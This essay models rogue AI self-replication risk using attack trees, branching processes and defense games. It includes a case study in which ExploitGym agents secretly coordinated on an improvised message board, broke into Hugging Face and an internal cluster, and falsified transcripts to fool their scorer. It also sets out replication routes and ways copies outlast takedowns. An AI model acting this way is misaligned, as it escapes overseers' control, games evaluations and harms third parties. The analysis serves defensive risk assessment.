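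Suppose an agent in the invented tree has $20,000, gets one attempt at each step and must choose its steps in advance. The best set it can afford is intrusion, copying the weights out, the open-weight model and staying in operation. This set costs $17,000 and succeeds with probability 0.105.

With the same budget, an agent that chooses as it goes can do considerably better:

- It tests the open-weight model first, and steals its own weights if the model is inadequate.
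- If the model is good enough, it tries to earn money for servers.
- If it cannot earn enough, it breaks into somebody's computers instead.

None of these routes costs more than $20,000. The agent runs out of money only if it earns enough but then cannot rent servers, because a break-in and a month of operation would put it over budget. Its chance of success is 0.155, close to the 0.161 it would have with enough money to try everything.

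An average cost within the budget is not enough to make a plan affordable. Downloading a model and paying for servers costs $6,880 on average when the agent stops at the first failure, but an agent with $10,000 could never complete it. It would have spent $9,000 before it came to rent servers, and the full path still costs $14,000. (As before, this counts the expense of earning money but not the income.)

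*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) treats maximum and average cost separately. The maximum matters to an attacker who makes one attempt with a fixed budget, while the average matters to an attacker who makes many similar attempts. A rogue agent with little money and a single chance would be in the first position, and a large population of copies that share resources would be closer to the second.

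In the paper's main example, an attacker succeeds by disabling either of a system's two components. Each component has a fault with probability 0.5, and an attack on it costs 10 and works only if it has the fault. An attacker who must act before seeing the faults can attack both components, which costs 20 and succeeds with probability 0.75. An attacker who sees the faults first attacks one faulty component, or nothing if neither has a fault. The probability of success is still 0.75, but the cost is at most 10 and averages 7.5.

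Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg finds such strategies by turning the tree's binary decision diagram into a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. Even in this small example, the attacker who sees the faults before acting has 256 possible strategies, because there are four combinations of faults and four possible responses to each.

An agent that can check machines for weaknesses before attacking them has a similar advantage, because it would attempt a full intrusion only where it had a good chance of getting in. The example assumes that the agent gets this information without effort or risk, but a real agent's search would take time and might attract attention. Air and colleagues thought that finding suitable machines was probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, so much of the effort may move from the break-in to the search.

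### An opponent's choice as a probability

In all these models, the analyst works out which route the attacker will choose. Analysts can instead ask experts how likely each choice is and enter the answers as probabilities, as they might for a storm or a broken valve. The US Department of Homeland Security did this in its 2006 assessment of biological terrorism. It used event trees, which branch forward from a first event through what might happen next, and treated terrorists' decisions as random events.

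A committee of the US National Research Council criticised this in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008). It objected that the probability of a terrorist's decision did not depend on how much harm the attack would do, although terrorists choose their targets partly on that basis. Cox argued more generally in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008) that assigning probabilities directly to an intelligent opponent's actions can give ambiguous or mistaken results. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) likewise contrasts natural and engineering hazards with opponents who can observe weaknesses and adapt their plans.

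In *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the use of probabilities. They argued that all probabilities, including those for terrorism, depend on what the analyst currently knows, so terrorism is not fundamentally different. That seems right as far as it goes, since a defender who is unsure what an attacker will do can still think one choice more likely than another.

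The harder problem is that the attacker may learn something before choosing. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives the example of an attacker with two possible plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%, and either would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. In a simple analysis, the attacker will choose B because it is more likely to work, so the defender should defend only against B.

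But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it would not, in which case the attacker switches to A. Defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while defending against both saves 576,000. The experts' estimates of 30% and 60% were correct, but the analysis left out what the attacker would discover.

The rogue agent that tests an open-weight model is in a similar position. It pays for servers only if the model passes the test, which happens 40% of the time. In the other 60% of cases, it steals its own weights and hijacks computers. A defender might miss those cases by watching only the server market, because downloading a model and paying for servers looks like the cheapest path in the table of prices with retries.

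Published estimates can also change the choice they are meant to predict. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may not work, so the middle attack becomes certain. An AI agent with internet access could presumably read a published attack tree too.

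Brown and Cox recommend modelling what the attacker might learn, for example with a decision tree or a game tree, and choosing defenses that work reasonably well across the possibilities. They do not conclude that prediction is impossible. The National Research Council committee had made similar proposals. One was a decision tree in which the analyst keeps probabilities for events that are uncertain to the attacker, but assumes the attacker always chooses the option that serves them best. The committee also suggested game theory, and an optimisation model in which the defender invests first and the attacker responds. The calculation then produces the probability of each attack, so experts don't have to guess it. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (2011) uses one example to compare treating terrorists' decisions as uncertainties for the defender with treating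 them as choices by the attacker.

These models still require an assumption about what the attacker wants. The committee assumed that terrorists want to maximise the damage that the defender wants to minimise, and noted that the defender does better than the model predicts if the terrorists want something else. A rogue agent's aim is much less certain. An agent that copies itself only to help with some task might give up after one failed intrusion, while an agent that values its own survival might keep trying for months. If the analyst assumes that the agent will do whatever gives it the best chance of lasting thirty days, the resulting probability is an upper limit for agents with other aims, as long as the tree includes every route they could take.

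## Routes that nobody drew

Every result so far assumes that the tree lists all the steps an agent could reasonably use. Even the upper limit on a fully adaptive attacker's profit proves an attack unprofitable only if that assumption holds. Schneier acknowledged this problem in the article that made attack trees popular, writing that "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack". He called his own tree for the safe incomplete and invited readers to think of other ways in.

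### Which way the error runs

Suppose the invented tree leaves out a third way to get computers, in which a sympathiser lends them, with a 0.2 chance of success. Adding it raises the probability at the root only from 0.161 to 0.178, but the effect on defenses is more serious. In the original tree, preventing intrusion and earnings closes every path, so that defense looks complete. With the new leaf, an agent can still download a model, run it on the borrowed machines and stay in operation, with probability 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.04.

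A missing requirement has the opposite effect. Adding an installation leaf beneath the root, with the worm study's 69% success rate, lowers the root's probability from 0.161 to 0.111 and gives the defender another leaf that would stop the whole attack if blocked.

An analyst can't count on the two errors to cancel. Adding both leaves lowers the root's probability to 0.123, below that of the original tree. But an agent that can neither break in nor earn money now has a 0.028 chance of success, where before it had none. A missing requirement is also easier to discover than a missing alternative, because agents get stuck on it in tests, while analysts may discover the alternative only when an agent uses it.

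### 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of the premise because investigators have reconstructed much of what the agents did and why. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. In this test, an agent receives a program with a particular weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access.

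Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board they had improvised inside a shared service for installing software. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

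OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, accessed login details and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, according to The Record.

None of this amounts to replication. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) does not describe any agent copying its weights out, though it does not explicitly rule this out. The agents did complete the intrusion leaf of the invented tree, arguably in both branches that use it. Besides breaking into Hugging Face, agents had gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters by July 19. However, that cluster supported the virtual machines for tests, and controlling it does not by itself mean having access to the weights.

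An analyst who drew a tree for this test in advance would probably have shown one agent trying to escape one isolated environment. The tree might well have included the software service as a way out, since it was one of the few things the agents could reach. It would probably not have included cooperation between agents, because the test was designed to isolate them.

Leaving out information sharing between agents greatly changes the estimated chance of success. Suppose a route has three steps, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working out any one of them. An agent working alone has a one in a billion chance of completing the route, and with 1,200 such agents the chance that any of them succeeds is about one in a million. If they share what they learn, only one agent has to work out each step. The chance that at least one of the 1,200 does so is about 70% per step, or 34% for all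 three.

The real attack followed this pattern. One agent found working login details that other people had left exposed on the internet, and posted them for everyone. It later found a way to extract files from a Hugging Face server. A second agent reproduced the method, and another was the first to run commands on the server, then helped assign the others to different parts of the attack. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

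Some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tests, because the results would help the other agents. The models of profit-seeking attackers would not predict this from any single agent, which could expect only to lose by volunteering. These models might still apply if the analyst knew that the group existed and treated it as the attacker.

According to OpenAI, agents in training began leaving one another messages in May, and an internal team saw some of this activity late that month. The leaders who dealt with an outage of the software service in early July did not know how significant the messages were. The security team blocked the route that agents had used to gain administrator powers and rebuilt the service, which erased the message board. Tests resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight on July 8 and had a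 new message board later that day. An attack tree drawn from the May observations could have included cooperation. The new way out would have been much harder to include because it used a flaw that nobody had known about.

### The wrong motive

According to the first accounts of the attack, the models broke in to steal test solutions. OpenAI (2026) gave this explanation in July. Fortune (2026) gave the same one a week later, and cited a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

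In August, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents already knew how to produce the correct flag for any task, having worked it out within hours of starting the message board. But many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

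This conclusion has some weaknesses. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which ended on July 13. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them. But OpenAI reported the same main finding in its own August account, that agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag.

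The motive would have been hard to anticipate in an attack tree. If the root had been "pass the test by cheating", an analyst who knew how OpenAI scored the test would have ended the tree at submitting the flag, with no branch leading to Hugging Face. The agents broke in to meet a requirement they wrongly believed existed. An analyst therefore has to consider both what an agent needs and what it might think it needs, with less evidence about the second.

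A replication tree would have included a break-in, but only as a step towards running a copy. A defender who relied on that tree might have watched for very large transfers of weights and overlooked an attack that had another purpose. Such an attack is still relevant to replication, because an agent can complete steps of a replication tree while pursuing something else. If intrusion has already succeeded by the time an agent has any reason to copy itself, the probability at the root of the invented tree rises from 0.161 to 0.35.

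### A leaf called "other"

To find forgotten attacks, Schneier suggests giving the tree to someone else to add to, and repeating this, possibly over several months. This is easy and surely helps, but colleagues often share the same assumptions. If everyone at a company believes its test agents are isolated, they may all leave out the same branch. Schneier also suggests using a finished tree to list the assumptions that a system's security depends on. It would have been useful to list "The agents cannot communicate", since someone could then have checked it.

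An analyst can also admit that the tree is incomplete by adding a single leaf that stands for all the routes nobody has thought of. If this leaf sits beside the rest of the tree under an OR node, every blocking set must include it, and no one can deliberately block it. The tree then never shows a complete defense, which is probably accurate. But the leaf needs a value, and people have little basis for guessing the probability of something they haven't imagined.

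Analysts can use test runs to estimate how often a future success will use a route that has not yet appeared. They group the successful runs by route, count the routes that appear only once, and divide that count by the number of successful runs. If 40 runs succeed and 6 of them use a route that appears only once, the estimate is 6/40, or 15%. This method, called the Good-Turing estimate, comes from the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953.

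Suppose the analyst sets aside each of the 40 runs in turn and looks for its route among the other 39. The route appears there for 34 of the runs and is missing for 6. If the next run resembles the first 40, it should have about a 6 in 40 chance of taking a route not seen before.

The 15% is a share of successes, so it has to be converted into a probability for the leaf. If the routes in the invented tree account for 85% of successes, the total probability of success is 0.161 ÷ 0.85 = 0.189, and the "other" leaf needs a probability of about 0.034. Preventing the agent from staying in operation would then reduce the probability of success to 0.034, not to zero as in the original tree. Nobody has 40 successful runs that lasted thirty days, so for now the estimate is more useful for smaller goals, such as getting a working copy onto a second machine.

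The estimate also depends on what counts as a different route. If two of the six unusual runs differed only in the tool that copied the weights, an analyst might count them as one route seen twice. That would leave four routes seen once, and the estimate would fall to 10%.

Sorting runs by route can be difficult too. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation contained actions the agents had falsified, apparently as small tests of how to fool the scorer. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing to analyse this single incident.

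The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and a defender who acts on the results changes them. Suppose that, of the next 100 successes, 85 would use known routes and 15 would use new ones. The defender closes the routes that 80 of the 85 would have used, and those agents fail. Of the 20 successes that remain, 15 use new routes, so the share using new routes rises from 15% to 75%. If the agents look for another way instead of failing, the old runs are even less useful for predicting what they will find.

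Changes to the agent also matter. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed more reasoning and given harder tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Short tests with solvable tasks could therefore make new routes look rarer than they are. However, OpenAI also found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it gave the agents the instructions and software it uses in its products.

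Finally, the calculation treats each run as separate evidence, but a group of agents that share discoveries is closer to a single run. On the message board, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active for some hours joined the Hugging Face attack once it was under way. If each agent were counted as a separate run, the data would contain one very popular route and few or no rare ones, so the estimate would be near zero, even though no agent had used that route a day earlier.

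### Letting software search for routes

Analysts can have a computer generate the routes. An attack graph is a map of the positions an attacker can reach in a network and the steps between them. Software builds it from a description of the machines, connections, accounts and known weaknesses, and from rules for each kind of step. One rule might be that an attacker who can reach a machine and has a valid password for it gains control of that machine. The software applies the rules repeatedly until they produce nothing new. A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, can use the same rules.

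The software tries combinations that a person would not think of. OpenAI draws a similar lesson from July, writing that agents can combine weaknesses, login details and permissions into routes that are not apparent when people assess each one separately. The message board, for example, required only the permission agents needed to install software, and someone looking for weaknesses in the service might not have noticed anything wrong. But if the description had recorded that any agent could leave text in the service and any other could read it, a program with a rule about communication would have connected any two agents.

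Such a search covers everything that follows from the description, but it would not find the unknown flaws that let the agents reach the internet, because the description omits them. An analyst can partly make up for this by assuming that some service has an undiscovered flaw and running the search again. In the ExploitGym setup, a flaw in the software service alone would have been worrying, because the agents could reach that service and the service could reach the internet. But if the analyst assumes a flaw in every service, the agent can go nearly everywhere, and the graph is not much help in deciding what to fix.

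The description also can't cover everything. The July attack used login details that strangers had exposed and an application that another company's customer was running on rented computers. OpenAI wouldn't normally include either in a description of its own network.

A planner is also limited because it needs a goal. If the goal were replication, it would never produce a plan to break into a website to learn how a test is scored. Given the goal of passing the test and an accurate description of the scoring, it would produce a plan only to submit the flag. For the planner to produce the break-in, the analyst would have had to give it the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer.

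### Starting from the people in control

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, does not begin with a list of routes. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system under control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Researchers applied it to frontier AI in 2025. The analysis has four stages:

- Decide which losses to prevent and which conditions could lead to them.
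- Draw the control structure, which shows who can give commands to what, and what information comes back.
- For each command, ask when it would be unsafe. Someone might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it too early or too late, or end it too soon or continue it too long.
- Work out how each of those situations could arise.

In the ExploitGym tests, one important command was to stop the evaluation. In the third stage, analysts would ask what happens if nobody gives that command when it is needed, and in the fourth they would look for reasons why nobody gave it. For example, the people who could stop the tests might not receive a warning or might not understand it. Both are close to what happened. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity, and responders traced it to agents using the software service as a message board and as a way into the network. The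 staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the leaders handling the outage did not understand what the message board meant.

An analyst could have identified this weakness without knowing how the agents would communicate, which flaws they would find or what goals they would pursue. STPA therefore covers some of the routes that nobody drew. Analysts can also add its findings to an attack tree. For example, "Nobody stops the run in time" could become a leaf that every path requires, which would give the defender something to block even on unknown routes.

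STPA does not calculate probabilities or costs, so it can't show which of its many scenarios deserves attention first. It also relies on a drawing that may be wrong. If the analyst draws 1,200 agents as 1,200 unconnected processes, the analysis will again miss cooperation unless someone asks what else might carry information between them.

An attack tree is particularly uncertain for rogue replication, because the developer's command to stop does not reach a copy on somebody else's machine. Server companies, the owners of hijacked machines and perhaps the police would then have to stop it, and they may have no arrangement for sharing what they have seen.

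## Growth, shutdown and defenders who respond

A rogue copy can start further copies, which can start more, while those outsiders work out what they are dealing with. An attack tree can't represent this growth because a tree can't contain a loop. In the invented tree, earnings pay for servers, and servers run a copy. But a running copy can also earn money, so the "earnings" node would need the root, "one copy sustains itself", beneath it.

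Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues exclude loops in their definition of an attack tree, so every path downward ends at a leaf and never returns to an earlier node. The upward calculations depend on this. If the root and earnings were in a loop, an analyst would need the value of each to work out the other.

Attack graphs can contain loops, which analysts often remove by assuming that an attacker never returns to a machine it has already taken over. *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2016) argues that this also deletes steps that real attackers can take. In a model of AI replication, the deleted steps would include those that increase the number of copies.

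### From one copy to a line of copies

An analyst can use the attack tree to estimate q, the chance that one attempt by a running copy produces a successor that sustains itself. A branching process then uses q to model how the number of copies changes over many generations. In the simplest version, the Galton–Watson process, every copy makes the same number of attempts, each attempt succeeds with probability q regardless of the others, and every successor follows the same rules. Francis Galton and Henry Watson devised it in the 1870s to study how family names die out.

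If each copy makes two attempts, it leaves 2q successors on average. With the invented tree's q of 0.161, the average is 0.32. A hundred copies would leave about 32 successors, then 10, then 3, and the line is certain to die out.

With q = 0.6, the average is 1.2 successors, so the population tends to grow by 20% a generation. A line started by one copy can still die out, because both of its attempts may fail. A copy leaves

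- no successors with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- one successor with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48
- two successors with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

Let x be the chance that a line started by one copy eventually dies out. If the copy leaves no successors, the line is over. If it leaves one, the line dies out with probability x, because the successor is in the same position as the first copy. If it leaves two, both of their lines have to die out, which has probability x². Therefore

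x = 0.16 + 0.48x + 0.36x²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 4/9 (about 0.44). The chance that the line has ended after one generation is 0.16. Putting 0.16 into the right-hand side gives 0.25 for two generations, and putting in 0.25 gives 0.30 for three. The figures keep rising but never pass 4/9, so the chance that the line eventually ends is 4/9.

If ten separate copies have the same q, the probability that all ten of their lines die out is 0.44¹⁰, or about 1 in 3,300. Chance is therefore much more likely to end a small population than a large one.

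*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) applies the same model to an AI agent that can start other agents if somebody approves each request. If every agent makes b requests, the line dies out on its own when the approval rate is below the critical value of 1/b. Above that rate, only a limit on the total number of activations contains the agents. Nobody sets such a limit for copies on other people's machines.

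Small changes near the threshold have large effects. Lowering q from 0.6 to 0.5 makes each attempt a sixth less likely to succeed but reduces the line's chance of lasting indefinitely from 56% to zero. An agent can also cross the threshold by trying more often. With q still at 0.161, seven attempts per copy produce an average of 1.13 successors, which gives a line about a 25% chance of lasting indefinitely.

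### One takedown, many copies

These calculations treat every attempt as independent, but copies of the same agent have a lot in common. For example, the 0.161 chance of success averages two cases, 0.29 if a good enough open-weight model exists and 0.075 if none does. With seven attempts, a copy leaves an average of 2.0 successors if the model exists and 0.5 if it doesn't. The line therefore tends to double or halve each generation, rather than grow by the overall average factor of 1.13. Its chance of lasting indefinitely is about 35%, compared with 25% if attempts were independent.

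Copies may also run the same software, contain the same flaws or rent from the same company, so a single discovery could let defenders remove many at once. If q is 0.6 and each generation has a 5% chance of a takedown that removes every copy, the average population still grows by 14% a generation (1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14). But the chance of avoiding a takedown is 36% over twenty generations (0.95²⁰) and falls towards zero as the generations pass. The population is therefore certain to die out eventually, but its average size still grows without limit because the few populations that escape for a long time become large enough to raise the average.

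A takedown that misses a few copies is much less effective. If defenders remove 90 of 100 copies, the remaining ten have only a 1 in 3,300 chance of all dying out. They may also be the hardest to remove. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) compares this to antimicrobial drugs, which can clear the susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to cause later infections.

Cadotte gives several other ways a population can grow even though each part of it seems to be under control. One is a steady supply of new lines. If 100 new rogue copies appear in every generation and each copy leaves 0.32 successors on average, the population settles at about 147 (100 ÷ 0.68), even though every line eventually dies out. If an expanding population of authorised agents produces the new copies, the number of rogue copies can grow too. Two lines that would each decline alone can also grow together if each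 helps the other reproduce, as might happen if one were good at breaking in and the other at earning money.

Alternating between two defenses can fail even if each would work by itself. Suppose defenders clear hijacked machines in odd months and rented servers in even months. Each copy that escapes a sweep starts two copies in the group just cleared, then stops running. If defenders cleared hijacked machines every month, the copies would be gone by the second month. Alternating lets the population double every month, because the copies are always in the group that defenders cleared last.

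The order of good and bad periods also matters. Suppose a population of ten copies is equally likely to double or halve in any given generation. If doubling and halving alternate, the population is back at ten after four generations. If every generation repeats the first one's result, there is a 50% chance that the population reaches 160 in that time. An analyst who knew only the odds for a single generation therefore could not estimate the chance of reaching 100 copies by a deadline.

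### Copies that share what they learn

Attack models usually leave out learning. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) lists two common assumptions: the attacker does not get better during the attack, and success against one weakness does not change the odds against similar ones. Copies that inherit their parent's notes would violate both assumptions. In the invented tree, an agent that has learned to break in and has its own weights only needs to keep the next copy running, so q rises from 0.161 to 0.5, which is exactly the threshold when each copy makes two attempts.

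Copies might also share discoveries with one another, as the agents did before the Hugging Face attack. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of N agents that work together on each attempt to add more. In each interval, the population changes on average by

N × (κp − μ)

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, κ is the number of agents a success adds for each existing agent, and μ is the share of agents lost. The population grows if p is greater than μ/κ. If agents work separately, p does not depend on how many there are, so the size of the population makes no difference to whether it grows. If they share discoveries, p rises with N:

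p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

The chance of success in a test with N₀ agents is p₀, and β measures how much collaboration helps. In the paper's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, but the population needs a 20% success rate to grow. Collaboration helps only slightly, with β = 0.035, so doubling the population lowers the chance of failure by 2.4%. A population of more than about 463 agents would still grow, although no individual agent is more capable. Ecologists call this kind of threshold a strong Allee effect, after the ecologist who found in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in groups.

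A test with 16 agents would therefore look reassuring. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16. They recommend increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled environments and measuring how p changes.

The numbers are illustrative, and the assumption that μ stays constant is doubtful, since a larger population should be easier to notice. If a success adds one agent for each existing agent, μ is 20% in the example. Raising it to 25% would increase the critical size from 463 to about 2,900. Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting μ vary with population size, but nobody has the data to determine how.

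### Steps that have to come in order

An ordinary AND node requires the attacker to complete all its children in any order, while a sequential AND node requires the attacker to finish each child before starting the next. "Pay for them" should be sequential in the invented tree because the agent needs the money before it can rent servers. According to *Consistent and Compatible Modelling of Cyber Intrusions and Incident Response* (2025), analysts used sequential AND nodes long before researchers formally defined them in 2015.

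Order matters most for calculating time, because the children of a sequential AND node cannot overlap. With the invented times, an agent can set up an open-weight model in one of the ten days it spends breaking into a computer, so that path takes 10 days instead of 11. Paying for servers takes 31 days instead of 32, but stealing the weights still takes 12 because the agent must break in before it can copy anything.

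A tree with sequential nodes is called dynamic. Each attack on it is a set of leaves and a record of which ones must come first. If no branches share a leaf, the analyst can still calculate values in one pass from the leaves up. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues describe analyzing dynamic trees with shared leaves efficiently as an important open problem, partly because standard binary decision diagrams ignore order. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2021) solve part of this problem in *Attack time analysis in dynamic attack trees via integer linear programming*, which gives a way to find the minimum time an attack takes. They turn the tree into a list of linear conditions on times and yes-or-no choices, which standard software can solve, but this is not a general method for calculating other values.

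*An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) argues that sequential nodes also introduce an ambiguity. Suppose an agent must break into a machine and then install a model, where installation consists of downloading and configuring the model. It is unclear whether the agent may download the model before breaking in. The definition used by Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues does not allow this, though they acknowledge that the other reading is reasonable.

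None of this allows for a step being undone, such as when a server company closes an account. The software by Dorfhuber and colleagues has "reset" links for this, and other links that let one event trigger another. Analysts can export such a tree to a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach.

### Defenses in the tree

An attack-defense tree adds the defender's actions as nodes. A defense disables the attack step it is attached to, and the attacker may be able to disable the defense. Schweitzer's *Attack–Defense Trees* (2013) showed that when the only values are true and false, these trees are equivalent to a class of two-player games in which one side wins and the other loses.

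Copae and colleagues use these trees to compare what the defender spends with what the attacker must then spend. The defender chooses first, and the attacker sees the defenses and picks the cheapest attack that still works. In their example, a thief takes money from a bank account, either at a cash machine or through online banking. The costs have no units:

| Defender spends | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|
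| 0 | 80 |
| 20 | 90 |
| 50 | 140 |

With no defenses, the thief uses phishing, a deceptive message that gets the victim to reveal both a username and a password. Phishing is a shared leaf. When Copae and colleagues redrew the tree so that the thief had to phish twice, the results became 90 for a defender who spends nothing, 150 for one who spends 30 and 165 for one who spends 50. A defender who relied on the redrawn tree would spend the first 30 on covering the cash machine's keypad. In the correct tree, covering the keypad alone achieves nothing, because the thief would still phish for 80.

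The same method works on the invented replication tree. Suppose a defender can stop agents from copying the weights out for $3,000, from renting servers for $2,000 and from breaking in for $10,000. The best options are then:

| Defenses | Defender spends | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $13,000 |
| Guard the weights | $3,000 | $14,000 |
| Guard the weights and block rentals | $5,000 | $15,000 |
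| Block intrusion and rentals | $12,000 | None |

The defender's first $5,000 raises the agent's costs by only $2,000, because the agent switches to another path. For $12,000, the defender can close every path. The two cheaper purchases would help only against an agent whose budget fell within that $2,000 range.

Copae and colleagues assume that all the defenses are in place before the attack begins. This assumption suits fixed defenses, such as a locked door, better than a security team that reacts to what it sees. They acknowledge that their example leaves out changing systems, uncertain values and the constraints on real organisations.

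### When an extra step hurts the attacker

In trees made only of AND and OR nodes, an extra step never hurts the attacker, but Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that this rule can fail in dynamic trees, which can also require steps to happen in order. Suppose an analyst required the agent to get a model before getting computers. Intrusion is a leaf in both branches, so it would have to finish before it started. An agent that downloaded a model and paid for servers would reach the root, but it would fail if it also broke into something. The failure comes from how the tree is drawn, and splitting intrusion into two leaves would fix it.

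More realistically, a noisy step can alert defenders. In the invented tree, an agent that attempts every leaf succeeds with probability 0.161, while one that only downloads a model and pays for servers succeeds with probability 0.08. If any attempted intrusion, successful or not, makes defenders search harder and lowers the chance of staying in operation from 0.5 to 0.2, the agent that attempts everything succeeds with probability 0.064. It would then do better not to try breaking in.

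The AI system would do better still to try the quiet steps first. Its chance of success is 0.11 if it attempts an intrusion only after failing to get a model and servers quietly. The order of the steps therefore affects the probability of success as well as the cost.

Defenders can set up a decoy, a machine that looks easy to break into and exists only to raise an alarm. In an ordinary attack tree, a decoy is a leaf that doesn't help the attacker reach its goal, so it has no effect on the result. In practice, it might be one of the better defenses, at least against an agent that can't tell it from a real machine.

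### Decision processes, games and simulations

A Markov decision process can represent alerts and loops because the analyst describes the situations the agent can be in and how each action leads from one to another. A situation can include whether defenders are alert and how many copies are running. In the partially observable version, described in *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (2017), the attacker also starts out unsure how the network is set up and has to find out. Hoffmann notes in *Simulated Penetration Testing* that companies have used simpler planning methods commercially since 2010, but that these methods ignore how little a real hacker knows at the start.

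The number of situations to track grows quickly. A single copy in the invented tree can be in up to 729 situations. Tracking two copies separately gives about 531,000, and recording whether defenders are alert doubles that. The analyst also has to estimate how an alert changes each step's chance of success, and no experiment described so far provides these estimates.

Even the starting point is hard to describe. A company can describe its own network in detail, but nobody can do so for all the machines a rogue agent might reach.

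In a game-theoretic model, the defender also makes choices. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) considers an attacker who is already somewhere inside a network. The defender does not know where the attacker is, treats every position short of the targets as equally likely, and acts at random times. The attacker knows about the defenses, completes a random number of steps between the defender's actions, and may have to return to an earlier stage. The solution gives a good defense and the attacker's best response to it. The analyst has to specify what each side knows and, again, assume the agent's goals. The attacker is also in only one place at a time, so the game would need considerable changes to cover a population of copies.

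A simulation has the fewest restrictions. It can follow thousands of copies that learn, share servers and disappear together, and it can repeat the whole history many times. But if 35% of runs end with more than 1,000 copies, it may be hard to say why, whereas anyone can trace the result of a small tree back to a leaf. Analysts can recover some of that clarity by changing one assumption at a time. They can also test the program on a case with a known answer, such as two independent attempts per copy with q = 0.6, where about 44% of simulated lines should die out.

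People can play the defenders too. In an exercise by the research organisation RAND, participants advised the President on a cyberattack. They did not learn until about a week later in the game that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. The worm built by Guan and colleagues spread to most of its test network within a week of real time. A simulation could vary the delay and count how many copies exist by the time defenders know that AI agents are responsible.
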